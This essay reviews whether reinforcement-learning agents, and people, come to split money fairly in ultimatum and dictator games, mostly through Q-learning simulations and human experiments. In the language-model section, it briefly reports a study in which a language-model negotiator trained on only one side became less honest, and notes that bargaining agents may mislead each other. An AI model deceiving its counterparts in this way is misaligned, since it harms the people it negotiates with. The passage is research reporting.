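Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to competition between the two objectives. Two comparisons of a single round's rewards help to locate it.

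A proposer who offers 0.3 instead of half, to a responder who would accept it, gains 0.2 in money, weighted by 1 − ω, but loses the fairness reward r, weighted by ω. The proposer should stop making low offers when ωr exceeds 0.2(1 − ω). When ωr is smaller than that, a responder who lowers its acceptance threshold invites a lower offer, so it has the same reason to demand half as a selfish learner does. When ωr is larger, the proposer offers half whatever the threshold is, and the responder no longer needs to threaten to reject low offers.

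The responder's threshold then matters only when the proposer explores a low offer, about once in 300 rounds. Accepting 0.3 earns 0.3(1 − ω). Refusing it earns ωr, because both players get nothing and the model counts that as equal. With r = 0.2 and ω = 0.5, accepting earns 0.15 and refusing 0.10. At ω = 0.8, accepting earns 0.06 and refusing 0.16. The low threshold should therefore be common only between these two boundaries:

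| Fairness reward r | Proposer offers half regardless above ω = | Responder refuses stray low offers above ω = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The estimates reproduce several of the findings. A larger r moves the changes to lower weights, as in the simulations. At ω = 0.8, the low threshold should prevail only for r between 0.05 and 0.075, consistent with the narrow reversal Zhang and colleagues found at high weights. At ω = 0.2, responders should not return to demanding half until r passes 1.2, and in the simulations they did not do so within the range tested.

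However, the estimate for proposers is too high. In the simulations, proposers in half–low came to prefer offering half once ω passed about 0.3. The estimate assumes that a proposer knows the full value of repeated low deals, but many proposers probably never make enough of them in a row to learn it.

Zhang and colleagues call the responders at middling weights "forgiving" and see a resemblance to everyday experience. The resemblance is loose because these responders almost always receive half. Their tolerance affects only the occasional offer that a proposer makes by accident, not regular unfairness.

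### When a refusal counts as fair

Both players receive the reward r whenever their payoffs match, including when a refused offer leaves both with zero. In Fehr and Schmidt's utility, a refusal only spares the responder the penalty for being behind. That penalty grows with the gap between payoffs, whereas an accepted offer of 0.49 earns no more fairness reward than an accepted offer of 0.1.

The difference matters most when ω is close to 1 and money hardly counts. An offer of half is then the only one that guarantees equality, since both players get 0.5 if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses. A low offer produces equality only if the responder refuses it. An offer of 0.8 never does, because it is the highest amount on the menu and no responder can refuse it. So proposers always offer half, and the responder earns r with any threshold, even 0.8, which rejects an offer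 of half. Zhang and colleagues report that all three thresholds become about equally common.

If so, about a third of the offers fail, and each player averages roughly 0.33 per round instead of 0.5, while the fairness reward stays at its maximum. A pair that never made a deal would get the same fairness reward. The high share of even offers at this extreme therefore overstates how often the players divide anything.

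Responders' return to demanding half at ω = 0.8 also depends on this definition. If agents earned r only for a deal at half, refusing an occasional low offer would earn nothing while accepting it would still earn some money, so responders would have no clear reason to raise their thresholds again. The rise in even offers would probably remain, because proposers would still earn r from an accepted half. Running the model with this change would test both predictions.

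### A fair-minded responder and a selfish proposer

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two roles different weights because responders in experiments seem more sensitive to fairness than proposers. The proposer's weight is zero and, in the setup described earlier, it observes only its own last offer. The responder keeps both tables and observes the full state.

When the responder gave little weight to fairness, pairs ended in low–low, as two selfish agents did. As r and the responder's ω rose, both players moved to half, and at high values nearly all used the fair strategy. Rewarding only the responder for equality was therefore enough to make a selfish proposer offer half.

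Refusing earns the responder ωr at once, so a refusal no longer needs better later offers to be worthwhile. With r = 0.2, this reward alone beats accepting an offer of 0.3 when ω is above 0.6, and the prospect of even splits could make refusing worthwhile at lower weights. The proposer can learn that low offers earn nothing and that offering half earns 0.5 without seeing the responder's threshold. Selfish responders could not keep up their demands under the same conditions. But much of the extra robustness comes from rewarding the responder for the refusal itself. With a bonus only for even deals, the responder would again have to learn that holding out leads to better offers.

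Demands for 0.8 stayed rare in this version even when the responder cared almost only about fairness. A selfish proposer facing such demands could learn to offer 0.8, and the responder would then lose its reward because the deal was unequal. When both players care only about equality, the proposer never offers 0.8, so nothing discourages the responder from demanding it.

### Language models trained on their own share

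Large language models are first trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they begin reinforcement learning with existing patterns of negotiation rather than random tables. Reinforcement learning then makes the messages that earned more reward more likely. Several recent studies have trained these models to bargain with no reward for equality.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) includes an ultimatum game played in conversation. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, proposes how to split a pool of $100 to $10,000, and an untrained copy of it responds. The responder can accept, reject or make a counter-offer, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after four, six or eight turns. The proposer's reward is its share divided by half the pool, so an even split earns 1 and taking everything earns 2. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

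After up to four rounds of training, the average discounted reward on new games rose from 0.80 to 0.99, and the share of training games ending in a deal rose from 94% to 98.9%. The split can't be inferred from either figure, because an immediate even split scores 1 and a 55% share one turn later scores 0.99. Jiang and colleagues report that the reward before discounting also rose, with some of the largest gains in this game, which suggests that the proposer kept more. They do not give the final shares. A version trained without any weight on later turns reached 0.94, within the margin of error of the version trained with that weight.

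Unlike in the Q-learning simulations, the responder here never learns, so it can't discover that refusing brings better offers. Each conversation also opens with the proposer asking a scripted question about what a fair split would be, which may push the responder towards an even division whatever the proposer has learned.

Both players learn in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). In its Trust-and-Split game, two models exchange messages and then each asks for some of a pile of coins. If they ask for more than there is, the coins are split in proportion to their requests, and neither can refuse the split. The coins can be worth more to one player than to the other, so both do better over many rounds if each gives way when the other values the coins more. Models trained on their own reward started out fairly cooperative but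 ended up with the payoffs of greedy play.

If both players ask for everything, the rule gives each of them half the coins. The split is equal even though neither player acted fairly, and it wastes value. In a related game by Piche and colleagues, an item can be worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Splitting it in half yields a total value of 5.5, while giving it all to the player who values it more yields 10.

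Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes the partner's gains into account. It reinforces actions that also help the partner when the agent has been doing well lately, and discourages them when the agent has been doing badly. The resulting agents earned more together and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. They were not rewarded for equal payoffs, so their cooperation resembles that of the Q-learning responders, which also gain by making their behaviour depend on their partner's.

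Self-interested training can also miss an even division in price bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a language model trained to play both buyer and seller against itself settled on prices that favoured the seller rather than on the midpoint, and closed fewer deals than before training. Normalised total welfare fell by up to 0.14 when the two sides had different information. Training only one side moved the agreed price in that side's favour and made that side less honest. The buyer and seller can walk away, as a responder can in the ultimatum game, but they also argue and may mislead each other, so the result is weak evidence about a game in which one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse.

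Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained models on a game of splitting two dollars with a reward that works against equality. A player scores 1 for getting more than the other, −1 for getting less and 0 for a draw. An even split and a failure to agree both count as draws, so the models have no incentive to prefer the even split to no deal. Zhang and colleagues' fairness table also scores those two outcomes the same, but gives both the full reward. Wang and colleagues' method raised the smaller of two models' average win rate against other models in this game from about 28% to 34%, but they measure success by win rate, which doesn't show how the players divided the money.

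## Does payoff-seeking alone explain human fairness?

From their simulations of learners who come to split evenly, Zheng and colleagues draw a conclusion about people. They write that an "endogenous factor is sufficient to explain the emergence of fairness" and that exogenous factors are not needed. The endogenous, or internal, factor is the wish to earn as much as possible over time. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

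1. The agents pursue only their own accumulated payoff.
2. Nothing else in the model produces fairness.
3. The agents behave as people do.
4. So the pursuit of one's own payoff is enough to explain human fairness, without outside factors.

The claim that the agents seek only payoff is nearly right. But payoff-seeking is probably not the only cause of their fairness, because in the model the same two agents always play each other and both know what the other last demanded. The comparison with people holds for some features of repeated bargaining, but not for single meetings between strangers, where fairness is hardest to explain.

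### What the agents want

The agents' only reward is their own share of the sum. Agents that alternate roles may not quite maximise their total earnings, but this matters little because the fixed-role simulations avoid the problem and gave similar results.

Patience matters more than payoff-seeking alone. Agents with a discount factor of 0.1 seek payoff just as much as agents with 0.9, yet they settle on low offers. Even splits emerge when agents pursue payoff patiently and their learning rate is low enough to preserve past experience.

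People look ahead in some games. Na and colleagues' participants planned about two rounds ahead when their refusals could raise the next offer. A 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues cites an experiment in which experienced trust-game players trusted much less when the number of rounds was fixed than when the game could continue indefinitely. These findings support the assumption of patience, but only for games with later rounds.

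### What the model supplies besides the motive

Zheng and colleagues contrast the desire for payoff with the factors earlier models relied on, including population structure, role assignment, noise, reputation, spite and empathy. It is odd to count spite and empathy as outside factors, since they are as internal to a person as the desire for money.

It is also doubtful that the Q-learners do without noise. They choose at random in one round out of 100, and a responder in a pair that has settled on low offers learns what refusing does only by refusing at random. This exploration can be seen as part of learning rather than as outside noise, but the errors in Gale and colleagues' model, where agents mistake one game for another, are also internal to the agents.

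The fixed partner is a larger omission. Direct reciprocity, which depends on meeting the same partner again, is an established explanation of cooperation, and Zheng and colleagues themselves list it in the review among the classical mechanisms that researchers adopted from imitation models. A fixed partner makes direct reciprocity possible in the ultimatum game too.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a responder meets one of n proposers at random in each round, and all of them offer 0.3. A single refusal makes the proposer who receives it offer half from then on. The refusal costs the responder 0.3. It brings an extra 0.2 whenever the same proposer comes round again, which happens with probability 1/n. With γ at 0.9, all later rounds together count for nine times as much as the present one, so the expected gain is:

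0.2 × 9/n = 1.8/n

With a fixed partner, a responder gains six times as much from refusing low offers as it gives up. With six proposers it breaks even, and with more it loses. If the low offer is 0.1, refusing is worthwhile with up to 35 proposers. The real limits are lower, because each responder would prefer to let others do the refusing.

A selfish responder could gain by refusing a low offer in the experiment by Avrahami and colleagues. Responders met one of four proposers at random, so the expected gain from turning down 30% would be 0.45, more than the 0.3 given up. But in experiments where nobody meets the same person twice, refusing earns a selfish responder nothing, however patient they are.

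The agents also have unusually good information, because after every round the proposer knows the lowest offer the responder would have accepted. In evolutionary models such as the one by Nowak and colleagues, similar information counts as reputation, and fairness depends on how many proposers have it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the responder's threshold from the proposer's state, selfish learners stopped splitting evenly altogether. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a proper state "requires further experimental evidence".

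A fair reply to this objection is that the information comes from the pair's own dealings, with no gossip or third party, and people who bargain regularly do get to know what the other will accept. But they mostly learn this from acceptances and refusals, which reveal less than an announced minimum. Zheng and colleagues have not shown that the weaker information would be enough. In their 2026 review, they treat realistic states as a core challenge for the whole approach, since real people have incomplete information, limited attention and different ways of finding things out. A state with too much information makes learning very slow, and one with too little can keep agents from finding good strategies.

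The short menu of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 also helps produce equal splits, because once the learners abandon the high option, half is one of only two amounts left. The effect doesn't depend entirely on having three options, since it also appears in Wu and colleagues' learners, which adjust their offers gradually. But the students in Avrahami and colleagues' experiment could choose any whole number from 0 to 10 and still converged on 5. A model with only those three options can't explain why people prefer five points to four.

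Zheng and colleagues defend the claim that nothing beyond payoff-seeking is needed mainly with robustness checks. Even splits emerged whether roles alternated, stayed fixed or were random, which rules out one of the outside factors they list. But the agents in the line of 50 still had permanent partners and knew their last demands. None of the checks changed the partner, hid the threshold or moved the middle option away from half.

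Showing that payoff-seeking is sufficient to produce fair offers also does not show that other causes are unnecessary. Random errors and information about past acceptances each produce substantial offers in their own models, so by the same reasoning each would make the wish for long-run payoff unnecessary. A simulation shows only that a cause can produce an effect. To find out which cause operates in people, researchers have to compare how well the rival models fit human behaviour. Zheng and colleagues accept this in the 2026 review, where they write that other models of adaptive learning and bounded rationality may reproduce the same patterns and call for a systematic comparison.

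### Refusals between strangers

People turn down low offers in single anonymous meetings, where a refusal can't improve any later offer. Zheng and colleagues' agents never face this situation, because each pair plays 100 million rounds before the measurements begin.

Settled agents resemble people in how they divide the money, but they reach a deal far more often. In a pair that splits evenly, a deal fails mainly when the proposer explores a low offer or the responder explores a demand of 0.8. Each happens about once in 300 rounds, so roughly 1% of rounds end without a deal, including the few further failures these cause. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, people refused 16.2% of offers.

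Zheng and colleagues support the comparison with humans by citing an 80% rejection rate for offers below 20%. That rate is based on responders' thresholds, not on refusals of actual offers. It is also unclear which human figure it should match. The group's 2026 review says about half of people reject offers below 20%, while Güth and Kocher put the acceptance rate for offers well under 20% close to zero.

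When a responder in a fair pair occasionally gets an offer below its threshold, it refuses and loses money in that round. So the simulations do produce a disposition to refuse, though not the refusal rates observed in people.

The simulated pairs also took longer to form this disposition than the students in Avrahami and colleagues' study. They needed about 60,000 rounds before nearly all of them were making deals, which would take 164 years at one bargain a day. Around 60% of the students started at the equal split, and most of the remaining change took place within 50 rounds.

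The best reply is that people don't start from random tables or learn about each situation separately, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. Someone who has haggled over one thing can apply the lesson to another, and parents and friends teach children what counts as a fair share. But learning from parents and friends is social learning, which Zheng and colleagues set out to exclude.

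### Giving when nobody can refuse

The dictator game is a further test because the recipient cannot reject the offer, so the dictator always keeps the share it chooses. A Q-learning dictator with the usual three options, keeping 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, would learn to give 0.3, the least possible.

Taking turns with the same partner doesn't change this. Suppose that two agents alternate as dictators, and each gives half for as long as the other does. With γ at 0.9, the arrangement is worth 5 to each. If one of them switches to giving 0.3 and the other does the same, the one who switched first keeps 0.7 now, receives 0.3 in the next round and so on:

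0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.7 + … ≈ 5.1

In the dictator game, generosity never pays for any discount factor γ below 1, because a partner who returns the favour does so a round later, when the money is worth less. The partner can respond to a low offer only by being equally mean in return. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, which makes a low offer costly.

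Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, nevertheless found that 64% of dictators gave something. The average gift in such experiments is usually between 20% and 30% of the money, and perhaps a fifth of dictators split it evenly. Payoff-seeking accounts well for the roughly one-third who give nothing, but it doesn't explain the rest.

These gifts depend on the setting. In some experiments, dictators can also take money from the recipient. Engel reported that this option had no significant effect, but when Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014, they found that it clearly reduced giving. Selfishness doesn't explain the change, since selfish dictators should give nothing in either version. A fixed taste for equality doesn't easily explain it either, since an equal split is available in both. The result fits better with the idea that people follow a norm, and that the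 option to take changes what they think it requires.

Reinforcement learning can reproduce this generosity if agents learn from something other than the payoff from giving. In one model, agents adjust their gifts to the gifts they have received, but always keep at least as much as they have come to expect from others. Nearly all end up giving between 30% and 40%. Adding some agents who always keep everything changes the outcome considerably. The learning rule is closely related to the Bush–Mosteller rule, but the agents' generosity comes from the model's assumption that people treat others as others have treated them.

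Outside factors don't easily produce equal sharing in the dictator game either. *Emergence of Fairness Behavior Driven by Reputation-Based Voluntary Participation in Evolutionary Dictator Games* (2023) examines all 256 social norms of one type, which are rules for whether an action earns a player a good or bad reputation. When both players had to take part, fairness stayed below 34% under every norm. It rose when recipients could sometimes decline to play based on reputation, but fell again when that became too likely. A ceiling of 34% isn't low, since only about a fifth of people give half in the dictator game, but the model needs reputation to reach it.

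### Habits from repeated life

Defenders of self-interest attribute both the one-shot refusals and the dictators' gifts to habits that people bring into the laboratory from everyday life. On this view, people deal mostly with the same relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and learn that they benefit from insisting on a fair share and offering one. Ken Binmore is its best-known advocate, and Gale and colleagues, including Binmore, used it to explain why laboratory offers are higher than their model predicts.

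Q-learning could plausibly produce a habit of fairness that carries over to strangers, because an agent's Q-table doesn't change when its partner leaves. A responder from a fair pair who met a stranger offering 0.3 would still use values learned from equal splits, and could refuse about 50 times before it started accepting. Most laboratory sessions have far fewer rounds. Zheng and colleagues didn't move trained agents to new partners, but that simulation would be easy to run.

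Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich, prominent critics of the habit explanation, argue that people can tell a single meeting from a lasting relationship and behave differently in the two, and that our ancestors met enough strangers for this ability to be useful. In Avrahami and colleagues' experiment, responders lowered their demands late in the game, which supports this view. Avrahami and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that responders had been protecting a reputation. That supports Zheng and colleagues' account of repeated bargaining, but it makes it harder to argue that people refuse strangers' offers because they can't tell a single meeting from a lasting relationship.

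Cooper and Dutcher found that refusals of low offers become more common with experience. If refusals were a habit that no longer raises people's payoffs, they should slowly become rarer as people play against strangers. A habit that takes 50 rounds to fade could survive a short session, but slow fading can't explain an increase in refusals.

Cooper and Dutcher also found that a responder was less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. People seem to judge an offer partly by what they have recently received. Of the models Cooper and Dutcher compared, those with preferences for reciprocity, a wish to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, fitted the data best. Models with fixed preferences over who gets how much fitted less well, as did models of adaptive learning. The comparison predates Zheng and colleagues' agents, but the agents' foresight would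 have been useless in these experiments, because each responder's next offer came from a different proposer.

The amount of money at stake affects what people learn. In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) varied the stakes by a factor of 25 in the Slovak Republic. Inexperienced players behaved much the same at all stakes. With repeated play, responders refused less often at higher stakes, and proposers in the high-stakes games slowly lowered their offers. Slonim and Roth's learning model suggests that offers fell because refusals were rarer. In another experiment, designed to produce more low offers, responders learned to accept them only when the stakes were high enough.

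Payoff-seeking should push people in this direction, but the size of the stakes shouldn't matter to the Q-learners once they have settled. If every payoff is 25 times as large, every settled estimate is too, and the agent's choices stay the same because the gains and losses from refusing grow together. Stakes don't matter to Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse players either, because the lowest offer they accept is a fixed share of the sum. The effect of stakes on people suggests that they get something from refusing that doesn't grow in proportion to the money, such as the satisfaction of punishing an insult, and that a large enough sum can outweigh it.

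Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, studied what happens when responders have to wait. They had 168 students in Maastricht divide 10 euros, and half of the responders filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes between seeing the offer and answering it. The delay changed the results dramatically:

| | Immediate answer | Answer after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of 1 euro | 0% | 66% |
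| Acceptance of 2 euros | 16% | 75% |
| Most profitable offer | 5 euros | 1 euro |

Each condition had only 42 pairs, and only some of them involved offers this low, so the percentages are rough. The effect may also depend on the stakes. In a large internet experiment, a 24-hour pause reduced refusals when players stood to win big lottery prizes, but not when they played for ordinary cash.

A ten-minute questionnaire gives the responder no new experience of the game and doesn't change the payoffs, so learning from payoffs can't explain the difference on its own. Grimm and Mengel take the difference as support for the idea that refusing is an emotional impulse that people can control. The result also fits Binmore's view, because the immediate refusal could be the habit, and the delay could give people time to realise that they won't meet the proposer again.

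The habit explanation is therefore still possible, although it doesn't easily account for the rise in refusals among experienced players. But it doesn't support the claim that outside factors are unnecessary. Under this explanation, people are fair to strangers because they grew up among partners they met repeatedly, who remembered how they behaved. Zheng and colleagues build these same conditions into the model without counting them as causes.

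### Learning from one's own results and from others

Two-player Q-learning also assumes that people learn from their own experience, without copying others. Avrahami and colleagues' data help examine this assumption because their players, like the simulated ones, saw both the offer and the threshold after each round.

Of the 128 students, 48 chose five points in all 100 rounds and so showed no sign of learning. All the participants had been in an ultimatum experiment before, which may have helped them settle on five. The other 80 changed their choices, and Avrahami and colleagues tested whether regret predicted those changes. A proposer who offered 3 to a responder with a threshold of 5 earned nothing but could have earned 5 by offering 5, so the regret is 5. A proposer who offered 5 to a responder who would have accepted 3 gave away 2 points more than necessary, so the regret is 2. The correlation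 between regret and the change in the next choice was about 0.5 for proposers and 0.3 for responders.

Learning from regret differs from Q-learning, which updates only the value of the action taken. If a Q-learner offers half and the responder would have accepted 0.3, it has to try the lower offer to discover that it could have kept an extra 0.2. People who can see the responder's threshold can work this out immediately, which is probably one reason they need dozens of rounds rather than tens of thousands. They are still responding to payoffs, including ones they could have had but didn't get.

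Even so, people don't simply choose what earns the most. In one experiment, researchers gave proposers fixed probabilities that each offer would be accepted, so the proposers had almost nothing left to learn. Their offers fell somewhat but remained well above the most profitable level. Dislike of risk might explain part of the difference, since a more generous offer is also safer. But not yet knowing what responders will accept seems unlikely to explain all of people's generosity.

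Half of Avrahami and colleagues' participants also saw the median offer and median threshold of the other pairs in their group. This information did not significantly change average offers or demands, though equal sharing spread a little faster. People in this game seem to get most of the information they need from their own rounds, which is evidence for individual learning.

Imitation has more support in other games. In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues placed people on a virtual grid and recorded how they changed strategy in a simple game. The 62% figure for imitation comes from this experiment. In their review, Zheng and colleagues report that imitation was more common where neighbours used a wider variety of strategies. They consider it a limitation of imitation models that up to 38% of changes remain unexplained.

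Neither percentage measures reinforcement learning. The 62% may overstate how much people copy, because in a game with few strategies, a player who switches for reasons other than copying will often land on a strategy that a neighbour already uses. The remaining 38% may include errors and aimless experiments as well as learning from payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues found that people changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume.

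Standard imitation models also have problems. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) compared groups with a fixed structure with groups whose structure changed after every interaction. People updated their strategies in the same way in both, but not in the way assumed by the most popular models, in which a fixed structure promotes cooperation. Szolnoki and colleagues' account of fairness on a grid relies on similar copying, so it may be open to the same criticism, although the experiment did not involve dividing money. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right to look for an alternative to copying successful neighbours.

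Their own position has become more cautious. The 2024 study ends by acknowledging that behavioural experiments are still needed to show whether reinforcement learning is a reliable way to interpret human behaviour. The 2026 review repeats that the internal incentive is sufficient for fairness, but also describes imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary, with the choice between them depending on context. It lists the lack of direct experimental validation as a fundamental problem. Zhang and colleagues write that the approach is "not yet mature enough" to serve as a comprehensive model of human behaviour.

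Some of the necessary data already exist. In Avrahami and colleagues' experiment, 80 people changed their offers or thresholds over 100 rounds, and the data include both choices and both payoffs for each round. Half of the participants also saw what other pairs did. Researchers could fit models of Q-learning, regret and imitation to the same choices and see which best predicts each person's next choice.
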